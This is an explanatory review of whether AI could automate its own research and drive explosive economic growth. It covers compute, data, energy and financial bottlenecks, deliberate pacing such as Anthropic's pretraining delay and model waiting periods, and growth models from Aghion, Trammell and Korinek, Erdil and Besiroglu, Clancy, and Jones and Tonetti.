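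The last reply is that AI can be improved in many ways, some of which need little compute. Researchers can write faster code, improve the tools around a model, or refine an existing model instead of training a new one. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* lists costly experiments and retraining among the possible bottlenecks and concludes that none is decisive.

But the gains that need little extra computing power may be limited. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which the programs that do a chip's arithmetic already run at 50% of its maximum speed, so better code can at most double their speed. They also consider a model whose training involves two necessary processes. If each uses half the compute and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a thousandth, the total falls by only about half. Further improvements to that process would barely reduce the total. I expect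 this to produce spurts of rapid progress, with the length of each depending on how soon AI starts to help with the next process.

### Chips, training time, electricity, data and money

Over a few months, a company is limited to the chips it already has, though it can move them between uses. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI systems writing code inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips that are running AI researchers can't also run experiments, so at some point adding more AI researchers slows the research down.

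Training time also becomes a constraint within months. The longest training runs take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, so a company that trained every new model from scratch could produce only about four generations a year. It could instead keep improving the same model after its main training run. More efficient training would help too, since a method twice as efficient can produce an equally good model in half the time. Companies must then choose between getting that model sooner and getting a better one at the usual time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround can go.

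Over a year or more, the supply of chips can grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If thinking and compute were perfect complements, research effort would grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Lacking better data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort at the leading companies has grown about threefold a year, though they note that the recent surge in AI coding implies much faster growth at present. The growing supply of chips could therefore sustain roughly the historical pace of progress, but not a lasting acceleration. Progress would fall below that pace only if chip growth slowed.

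A shortage of electricity is one thing that could hold AI research back. A data centre with a fixed power supply can do more computing only by using less energy per operation. Physics sets a minimum, known as Landauer's limit, of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit of information a computer erases at room temperature. Today's chips use many orders of magnitude more, so the time it takes to build power plants and grid connections will constrain AI long before this limit does.

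A shortage of data may slow AI progress within a couple of years, but more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. A computer can check much of AI research in the same way. It can't do this in fields that depend on slow or costly real-world measurements, so a shortage of data could leave AI improving quickly at AI research but slowly at biology.

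Over the longest term, money limits the growth of computing power for AI. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue grows around threefold a year, with Anthropic among the exceptions. Investors cover most of the difference. They can do so for years if they expect large profits, but not indefinitely. If spending started at 1% of GDP and tripled every year, it would equal all of GDP in a little over four years. After that, investment in AI could grow only as fast as the economy.

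AI could loosen several of these limits. It already helps to design chips, and robots might one day automate the factories that make them. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. But factories take years to build, and someone has to build the robots first. Revenue from better AI also pays for more chips, but this loop too is slower than the software one. Hardware improvements would therefore add little to a software explosion in its first months, though they could restart one that had stalled.

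### When growth has to stay finite

Jafari and colleagues try to turn such limits into conditions that rule out a singularity. Let I be capability, and let a(I) be the fastest rate at which it can improve from level I, given limits on power, memory and bandwidth. A small improvement dI then takes at least dI/a(I) time. If these times add up to infinity over all higher levels, capability can't become infinite in finite time.

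Exponential or slower growth always meets this condition. Limits on resources can also rule out a singularity. If capability gains depend on compute raised to the power α and on software efficiency raised to the power γ (not the weight γ used above), a singularity requires α + γ > 1. Reinvested profits can produce a singularity only if returns to capital are increasing and the stock of capital is already above a critical level.

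Jafari and colleagues want operators to test these conditions by plotting the rate of improvement against capability, both on logarithmic scales, and checking whether the slope exceeds 1. They propose power caps and compulsory evaluations to keep growth within bounds. The mathematics is sound, but "no singularity" is a weak guarantee, since capability could still grow exponentially, even doubling every month.

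Their measure of capability is also a problem because it has a maximum. It records how close a system's errors are to the lowest achievable level on a set of benchmarks. Errors can't fall below that level, so the measure could never become infinite, however strong the feedback. A slope above 1 would still be a useful warning of acceleration on those benchmarks, but it would not show that capability in general was about to grow without limit.

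### Slowing down on purpose

Companies can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

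In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits.

Amodei also announced an experiment aimed at the feedback loop. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. He suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. It estimates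 that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the research milestone by about two months and the white-collar milestone by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to look further ahead, to superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay exceeds the wait because the rule applies to every new AI model, so it lengthens each cycle of the loop. The delay is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

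All these estimates come from one model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. They also depend on how scarce compute is. If experiments are the main bottleneck, keeping the newest model out of research for a few weeks would slow progress only a little, whereas limiting the compute available for research would slow it a great deal. Lifland favours such compute limits over rules that block models at particular levels of capability.

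A company that slows down alone also risks falling behind its competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. The signers said the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research did not yet exist, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

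## If AI can do most work, does economic growth explode?

The software loop runs inside a few companies on chips they already own. A second loop, through the whole economy, is slower, but its output can pay for inputs such as chips, power stations and factories. At present this loop is incomplete, because production needs both machines and people, and output can buy only more machines.

AI that could do people's work would make labour what Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call an accumulable input, one that an economy can increase by investing. They think this separates AI from electricity or the car, which changed daily life without raising the growth rate. In almost every conventional growth model, growth can accelerate sharply once labour is accumulable. How sharply depends on a few assumptions that are hard to test.

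### Machines that build machines

Suppose first that production still needs people, and that capital has its usual weight of about one third. If labour is fixed, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26% but doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines. Eventually all investment goes into replacement, and growth from investment stops.

Suppose machines can do every job. Trammell and Korinek show that output is then roughly A × K, where K is the stock of machines (including robots and computers) and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Let A be 0.5, let the economy reinvest 40% of its output, and let 5% of machines wear out each year. A hundred machines produce 50 units of output, of which 20 become new machines. Five old ones wear out, so the next year starts with 115. The year after that starts with 132, and growth continues at 15% a year even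 without new ideas.

That growth would be extraordinarily fast, but its rate would be constant. If technology, A, also improves by 2% a year, machines get better at building machines and the growth rate rises. After 35 years, A has doubled and growth is about 37% a year. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion.

Machines could do the research as well. The last column below uses Jones's equation for ideas, with research effort proportional to the number of machines, λ = 1 and β = 3. That makes the returns to research, r, one third, close to the estimate for the whole US economy. Technology again starts out improving by 2% a year. (The figures treat growth as continuous.)

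| Years after full automation | Growth with machines only | With steady 2% progress | With research by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 15% | 21% | 27% |
| 20 | 15% | 27% | 68% |
| 27 | 15% | 31% | Infinite |

After 20 years, output is 20 times its starting level in the first case, 75 times in the second and about 540 times in the third.

The singularity in the last column happens even though r is far below 1, the threshold for a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Here the machines doing the research multiply through ordinary investment as well as better ideas, so the acceleration doesn't depend on better ideas alone. I chose the 40% and the 0.5 for illustration, and they mostly affect the speed. The acceleration comes from assuming that machines can do *every* job, including building more machines.

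Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. People might still respond to fast growth by saving less, which would slow the building of machines.

### How much machines would have to do

Aghion and colleagues found that a singularity can happen even if people still do some of the work, provided the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. According to a margin note in a corrected copy of their chapter on Jones's website, the last step of their proof was wrong, but Trammell supplied a correct one, so the result stands.

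In the notation used so far, their condition is:

α + s × r > 1

Here α (alpha) is the weight of capital in producing goods, about one third today, and s is the weight of machines in research. If machines did all the research and r were 0.32, α would have to exceed 0.68, a threshold that Erdil and Besiroglu also derive. If machines did only half, α would have to exceed 0.84.

The threshold is sensitive to r. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that as research has employed a larger share of the population, the average ability of researchers has fallen. That decline would explain part of why ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Without that effect, Ekerdt and Wu put r at about 0.6. AI would avoid the decline in ability, because a company can run many copies of its best model. With r at 0.6 and research fully automated, α would have to exceed only 0.4, which isn't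 far above today's value.

All these thresholds depend on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. If it is below 1, the tasks left to people eventually limit growth, so growth explodes only if every task is automated. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below 1 the natural case, because if it were above 1, accumulating capital would cause explosive growth even without AI, and nothing like that has happened.

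Trammell and Korinek review a wider range of cases. The main ones are:

| What machines do | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| All production | Technology improves steadily | Growth rate rises forever but stays finite |
| All production | A fixed resource earns 5% of income | Constant, but more than ten times higher |
| All research, while production needs people | r = 1/3 | Rises from a third of population growth to half |
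| All research, while production needs people | r above 1 | Singularity |
| All research, while production needs people | Extra researchers can't push progress past a ceiling | Constant |
| All production and all research | Almost any r | Singularity |

The fixed resource in the second row could be land. Long-run growth is then total factor productivity (TFP) growth divided by 1 − α. If TFP grows by 1.3% a year and α is one third, output grows by about 2% a year. Full automation raises α to 0.95, because everything except the resource can then be accumulated, and output growth rises to 26%. Scarce land would rule out a singularity but still allow nearly explosive growth.

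That result assumes that the resource keeps earning 5% of income. If other inputs substitute poorly for it, its share rises as the economy grows, and it becomes a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek expect this to take a long time. Natural resources now earn less than 5% of income with no clear upward trend, and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface.

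The effects of automating research alone are much less certain. With r at one third and population growing by 1% a year, it would raise long-run growth from 0.33% to only 0.5%. But there could be a large temporary burst first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of those chips has been doubling about every ten months. A burst of that size might last long enough for the new researchers to work out how to automate production too, which would move the economy to the last row of the table.

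Automating research could also weaken the motive for doing it. A company that invents a better process profits only until somebody else improves on it. If AI shortened that period towards zero, investing in research would stop being profitable, even though faster progress was technically possible. Aghion and colleagues built a model in which innovation has two steps and only the first can be automated. In their model, speeding up the first step reduces the reward for human work on the second, and growth can end up slower than before.

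In another example from Aghion and colleagues, AI improves itself until its ability at cognitive tasks explodes, but production still requires physical tasks. Output then explodes only if the superintelligence can keep raising productivity at those physical tasks without limit. If physical laws cap that productivity, the explosion in intelligence may do little for growth.

None of this shows when full automation would arrive. Trammell and Korinek point out that it could come without any further improvement in robots, as long as a robot that can do all human work can be built at some price. Technological progress raises wages, so the robot eventually costs less than the worker, and its cost advantage then keeps growing. This is a good argument that full automation will eventually be profitable, but that could take several centuries.

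### Three routes to 30% growth

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to judge how likely explosive growth is. They count growth as explosive if gross world product, the world's total output, is at least 30% above its previous peak in a given year. They give three reasons to expect this.

The first is increasing returns. If an economy doubles its machines and workers, it should be able to double its output by duplicating every factory and office. But it has also doubled its researchers, whose ideas everyone can use at once, so output more than doubles. This mechanism produces the last column of the numerical example.

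The second reason is that cheap digital workers could make growth explode even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30% if an AI system that replaces one worker costs less than $150,000 × S^(10/7), where S is the share of output that the economy saves. They put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and an estimate of the brain's computing speed. At that cost, the economy would have to save about 20% of its output to reach 30% growth, which is a normal saving rate for a Western country.

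That calculation depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. A higher estimate raises the cost to $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Chip prices per unit of computing have been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold cost difference would disappear in about eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each, and adding one per worker would bring the cost to $115,000 and the required saving rate to 83%. Mass production should make robots much cheaper, but at those prices the argument works for desk jobs but not for most physical ones.

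Their third reason is that partial automation could cause a large one-off jump in output, even if the remaining tasks then limit growth. In one of their examples, machines take over 90% of tasks and output rises 100-fold. If the jump took 17 years or less, growth would average at least 30% a year over that period. The example assumes a practically unlimited supply of machine labour for the automated tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so many more chips would have to be built before such a jump.

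### How quickly automation would have to come

Suppose full automation would eventually multiply output 10,000-fold. Spread evenly over 80 years, that is 12% growth a year, well short of explosive. Over 35 years, it is 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition would take at most 30 to 40 years. They reason that AI that can do everything would plausibly need at most about ten orders of magnitude more computing than AI that first noticeably affects growth, and that better chips and software would close that gap fairly quickly.

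*The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 written debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Assuming AI that can do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

Clancy's argument starts from a simplified version of the model by Aghion and colleagues. Inventing things requires many tasks, and none can be skipped. Each task needs 1% more hours every year because innovation gets harder. Machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. The two effects cancel, so growth stays at 2% a year even though automation never stops. In this model, growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster than 1% a year or reaches 100%.

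This fits the twentieth century well. Machines took over dock work, assembly lines and calculation. The people who had done those jobs found others, and America's growth rate hardly changed. Clancy asks why the result should be different when machines take over cognitive work.

Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each replaced a small piece of a process, and firms had to reorganise everything around them at great expense. AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once with less reorganisation. Computing power, which an economy can buy more of, can also replace some of the human ingenuity that automation used to need. I think Clancy's history is good evidence that automation at the old pace does not make growth accelerate. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen at a faster pace, and his own model predicts an explosion if the pace rises enough.

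Clancy expects a slow pace because there will be "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow, new drugs need trials, and many professions require a licence. An AI system learning a job from experience may have to learn as slowly as a human apprentice, because the data arrives no faster. He thinks no single obstacle would prevent explosive growth, but all of them together would.

Besiroglu answers that an economy in great need of test results would spend more to get them sooner. It could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and replace some experiments with simulations. He also argues that anyone who claims a scarce material will be a bottleneck must show that it is vital, hard to replace even with much better technology, and so scarce that a huge effort could not increase its supply tenfold. This is a reasonable standard for one big bottleneck, but it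 doesn't really answer Clancy, who worries about the combined delay from many small ones, and nobody has measured that delay.

### Objections and odds

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth and rated each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it. The ones they took most seriously were regulation, inputs that cannot be accumulated, slow automation, and AI systems too unreliable to work without supervision.

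On regulation, they argue that the profits from AI would be so large that restrictions would have to be worldwide and last for decades to work. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled both out of the country from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government gave up and repealed the bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad. But a government can more easily restrict what AI does in its own hospitals and courts, and if most large economies did so, world growth would be slower.

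They start with a rough historical base rate for how often an input that cannot be accumulated becomes a bottleneck. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, the limit on how fast the human population can grow. This gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up a further tenfold. They then lower the figure because the obvious candidates are far from their limits. Energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. Even if output needed land in fixed proportion, a hundredfold expansion would allow about 17 years of growth at 30% a year.

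Unreliable AI could limit growth because people would have to keep supervising it. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this objection to explosive growth could plausibly succeed if people still did a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were only about one third. They consider both numbers pessimistic.

Each of the nine objections is unlikely to hold, and the chance that at least one does is lower than it would be if they were independent. Most of them would weaken together if intelligence proved very good at finding ways round obstacles, and strengthen together if it didn't. Allowing for this, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI able to do nearly all work arrives this century. (Their introduction gives even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen, which is a bolder claim because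 it includes the chance that such AI never arrives.) They call any probability below 20% unreasonably low, and Clancy's range is mostly below 20%.

The ratings are judgements, and the models behind them have never been tested on growth anywhere near 30%. Clancy's deepest objection is that economists choose simplifications that cause little error in normal conditions, and nobody knows which simplifications would fail in an economy growing ten times as fast. Erdil and Besiroglu give the same reason for avoiding high confidence, whether in predicting explosive growth or in ruling it out, while Clancy stays closer to historical experience.

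### Adding a timetable

Some models include the transition to full automation. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh fitted a model to economy-wide data and let the automated share of tasks rise to 100% by a finite date. According to Trammell and Korinek, wages in this model first rise, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't yet do, and then fall and stagnate at a low level.

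Workers can become replaceable before every task is automated. If automation advances faster than the economy can build machines, there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, and people do the rest. An extra machine then does the same work as an extra worker. If this lasts, growth follows the path of a machine-only economy, although some tasks still require people. The model assumes full automation by a finite date, so its results describe what would follow from such AI but are not evidence about whether it will arrive.

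GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, includes how AI feeds back into its own development. Trammell and Korinek report that it predicts nearly complete automation of research within several years, followed by rapid economic growth, and they note that parts of the model are speculative. The timing comes from assumptions about that feedback, and little economic data so far could confirm them. Erdil and Besiroglu co-authored GATE, and their earlier warning about extending growth models beyond observed conditions applies to it too.

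If AI has to learn jobs from data about those jobs, a different feedback loop may determine the pace. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which every task performed leaves data behind. The data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and lets them take over new ones. If the stock of machines is fixed, automation may be fast at first but is always slow in the end, because people's share of tasks shrinks as a power law. For example, the share might halve each time the elapsed time doubles, from 20% after ten years to 10% after twenty and 5% after forty. People keep those last tasks because machines are still too inefficient at them to be worth the cost.

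When the economy can also invest in more machines, the same model produces an explosion in finite time. This happens even if tasks substitute poorly for one another, machines wear out quickly and extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. The result depends especially on the assumptions that data never goes out of date and that, within any one task, enough data can make a machine fully replace a person. A job that changes every few years would violate the first assumption, and a service that customers want from a human would violate the second. The finite time may also be very long. The model therefore supports Clancy's view that learning is slow, but it undermines his conclusion if investment and learning both continue for long enough.

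### Software, chips and everything else

Most of these models treat technology as one thing, but AI could speed up several kinds of research that help each other. The number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency and chip performance, so progress in either one speeds up both. In a simple version with fixed spending on chips and AI doing all the research, progress accelerates if the r for software and the r for chips add up to more than 1. The chess estimate for software is 0.83, so chips would have to add only a little more than 0.17. The history of Moore's law implies an r of about 5 for chips, although Trammell and Korinek note that this assumes the chip industry gained nothing from research elsewhere. The simple version shows that progress would accelerate, but it can't be used to predict how soon because it leaves out the years it takes to build a chip factory.

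Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance of sustained acceleration from each loop on its own at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, in which AI helps to make more chips. These estimates are informal judgements. The order makes sense because chip production isn't limited by a shortage of new ideas in the way that research is, but the loops with better odds are also slower.

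*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the feedback loops in one model. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this means a dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

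In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. That 5% is enough because the software loop is already strong and needs only a small contribution from the rest of the economy. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough, which Clancy doubts. The six-year timeline also depends on recent trends in AI progress continuing. Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers have yet to estimate from data the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with these economic feedbacks included.

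## How much can a few hard-to-automate tasks slow growth?

The singularity that Davidson and colleagues describe requires automation to keep reaching new tasks quickly, but Charles Jones expects this to happen slowly. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have tried to estimate how much the remaining tasks would hold back growth. In their latest simulations, growth in 2040 is 2.3% under one set of assumptions and 13% under another.

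### From the cost disease to weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that some industries have to raise wages even though their productivity barely grows, because their workers would otherwise leave for industries where it grows faster. The slow industries therefore become more expensive and take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

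In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) contrasts a combine harvester with a restaurant. One combine can harvest millions of pounds of corn a day, and corn has become very cheap. A restaurant still needs a cook and a waiter to serve a family, much as it did fifty years ago, and people spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers.

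Michael Kremer formally modeled a related idea in 1993. According to Conversable Economist, he was inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. The quality of the shuttle's other parts made no difference. In slides published by the Hoover Institution (2025), Charles Jones treats AI as the next stage of the automation that began with looms and steam engines, and expects Baumol's problem to limit AI too.

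### The most that free tasks can add

Suppose AI makes some tasks free. Let X be the output of those tasks and Z the output of all the others. If the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is exactly 1/2, total output Y follows this rule, where a and b are fixed weights:

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

Let s be the share of all costs that currently goes on the X tasks. In a competitive market, each group's share of costs equals its share of the sum on the right, so a/X = s/Y and b/Z = (1 − s)/Y. Now let X become infinite. The first term disappears, which leaves:

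1/Y(new) = (1 − s)/Y

Y(new) = Y × 1/(1 − s)

Free and unlimited X can therefore multiply output by at most 1/(1 − s). For other values of σ below 1, the maximum multiple is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times | 1.13 times |
| 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

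At σ = 1 there is no limit, and making a single task free sends output to infinity.

The low values of σ imply surprisingly small gains. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so Charles Jones calculates that infinite software would make the country only 2% richer. According to Conversable Economist, he also finds that replacing all cognitive labour, which he assumes is half of all inputs, would raise GDP by only 19%. The 19% figure corresponds to σ = 0.2 in the formula. With σ at 0.5, the same change would double GDP.

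The formula also leaves out two things that would make the gain larger. It uses software's current share of costs, s, but free software would spread to tasks that people or other machines now do, so s would grow. It also holds the output of the remaining tasks constant, but if AI did all the cognitive work, some of the people who used to do it would become electricians or nurses, which would raise that output.

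Moving those workers to the remaining tasks could greatly increase the gain. If σ is again 0.5 and every worker and machine that AI frees up is just as productive in the remaining tasks, the output of those tasks also rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so the total gain is the square of the figure in the table. When the tasks that become free account for half of all costs, output is multiplied by 4 instead of 2, and when they account for 95%, it is multiplied by 400 instead of 20. Retraining that many people would take time, and many would be less productive in their new jobs, but over several decades the gain should still be well above the figures in the table.

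### Why computing's share of income fell

Computing has already come close to what the formula describes. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) track the share of American private business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment. That share rose from around 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

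Weak links would explain the fall in computing's share of income. When σ is below 1, making something much more plentiful cuts its price by proportionally more, so total spending on it falls. When σ is above 1, spending rises. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, its share of income should be large and growing by now.

But the share fell by much less than σ alone would imply. With σ = 0.5 and a fixed set of uses, every doubling of computing relative to total output would roughly halve its share, leaving almost nothing after a few decades. The share has fallen by less than a third since its peak because people kept finding new uses for computers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, better machines lower capital's share of income, and giving machines more tasks raises it. The computing data are therefore consistent with a low σ, but we can't use them to determine how low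 it is. They also largely exclude the recent spending on AI data centres, because they come from figures published in December 2024.

### Machines have improved faster than people

Jones and Tonetti's model divides production into tasks that either people or machines can do. The two are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, the average that one literature survey found for substitution between capital and labour. Two other papers they cite put the capital-labour figure between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all of these estimates as upper limits on σ, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

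A firm automates a task when machines can do it as cheaply as workers, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machines keep improving, while the workers they replaced would have improved very little. This holds if automation is gradual. If an AI system is already far cheaper than a worker when it becomes good enough to do the task, productivity also jumps immediately.

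To find out how much faster machines improve, Jones and Tonetti split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. The estimate for American private business since 1950 starts from labour productivity growth of 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. That left more labour for each of the other tasks, which, with σ = 0.3, raised labour productivity by about 1.43 × 1.7%, or 2.4%, a year. Automation therefore accounts for all of the growth, and subtracting its contribution leaves a baseline of −0.1% a year.

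TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the five industries Jones and Tonetti examined, the gap ranged from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers. These are minimum estimates, based on the assumption that the tasks firms automate are, on average, at least as expensive in labour as the ones they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines.

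No statistical agency counts automated tasks, so the researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to do it. The tool listed a hundred or more essential tasks for an industry that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one by decade. By this estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and the result is sensitive to it. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and below zero in software. The January version of the paper put the gap at 5 points or more. It is hard to doubt that machines have improved faster than people, since a graduate without a computer probably writes essays about as well as one did in 1950, but the figure of 3 points is much less certain.

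They also calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, or 57% if σ is 0.1. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. If AI follows the same pattern, growth will depend more on how quickly AI takes over new tasks than on superhuman performance at a fixed set of them.

### Two simulated futures

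To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on looking for ideas, which improve machines a lot but people by only 0.5% a year. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. In the notation used so far, λ = 1 and β = 3, so the returns to research, r, are one third. The economy invests 20% of its output in new capital, and the population grows by 1% a year.

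The model has two scenarios for how fast machines improve. In "continuing the past", all machines improve as fast as machines in private business have since 1950. In "Moore's law everywhere", all machines, including those that lay bricks or wash patients, improve as fast as machines in the computer industry did between 1987 and 2017.

At each speed, they try three assumptions about the last tasks. Machines may eventually do everything, 3% of tasks may always need people, or the human share may keep shrinking towards zero without reaching it. Tasks they think may need people for at least several decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

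The growth and income figures below come from Charles Jones's May 2026 slides, and the long-run outcomes come from the March version of the paper.

| | Continuing the past | Moore's law everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| Growth in 2040 | 2.3% | 13.0% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with steady 2% growth | 1.04 times | 3.2 times |
| Further ahead | 2.6% growth in 2060, 3.0% in 2080 | Income 23.5 times the old trend in 2050 |
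| If machines eventually do everything | Growth explodes after 2100 | Infinite income around 2060 |
| If the human share shrinks towards zero | Growth climbs towards 19% | Infinite income around 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to about 0.5% |

If past trends continue, all three assumptions about the last tasks give almost the same growth path for 75 years. An economist who saw 3% growth in 2080 could not tell from that whether growth would later explode or slow down.

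The "Moore's law everywhere" simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, more than twice the long-run American average of about 2%, so its calendar dates need some care. It makes more sense to count from whenever machines in general start improving like computers. Growth is 7.3% ten years after that and 13% after twenty. If the change began in 2027, growth would reach 13% in 2047.

The 19% figure is also sensitive to small changes in Φ (phi), Jones and Tonetti's measure of feedback, which is 0.95 if past trends continue. With population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth is Φ/(1 − Φ) per cent. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9% instead, and at 1 growth would accelerate without limit. Nobody can measure Φ precisely enough to tell which of these values is right. But the difference hardly affects the next few decades, because the economy approaches its long-run growth rate so slowly.

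### Why a slow start can end in an explosion

The slow start and the explosion come from the same mechanism. When capital's share of income is stable, output in this model depends mainly on the fraction of tasks people still have to do. When that fraction halves, each remaining task gets twice as much labour. With σ = 0.3, each halving raises output about 2.7-fold, whether the fraction falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

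Growth therefore depends on how long it takes for the number of human tasks to halve. At the historical rate of 1.7% a year, each halving takes 41 years, which adds 2.4 percentage points to annual growth. At 4% a year, Jones and Tonetti's starting rate for the computer industry, it takes 17 years and adds nearly 6 points. For growth of 30%, the number would have to halve in a little under four years.

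Each halving of the share of tasks that people do also funds more research, so the next halving comes somewhat sooner. If machines eventually do every task, infinitely many halvings fit into a finite time, and machines end up building machines without help. If 3% of tasks always need people, the share can halve fewer than three more times from its 2023 level of 19%. After that, growth can come only from people getting better at the remaining tasks, though output per person would already have risen more than tenfold.

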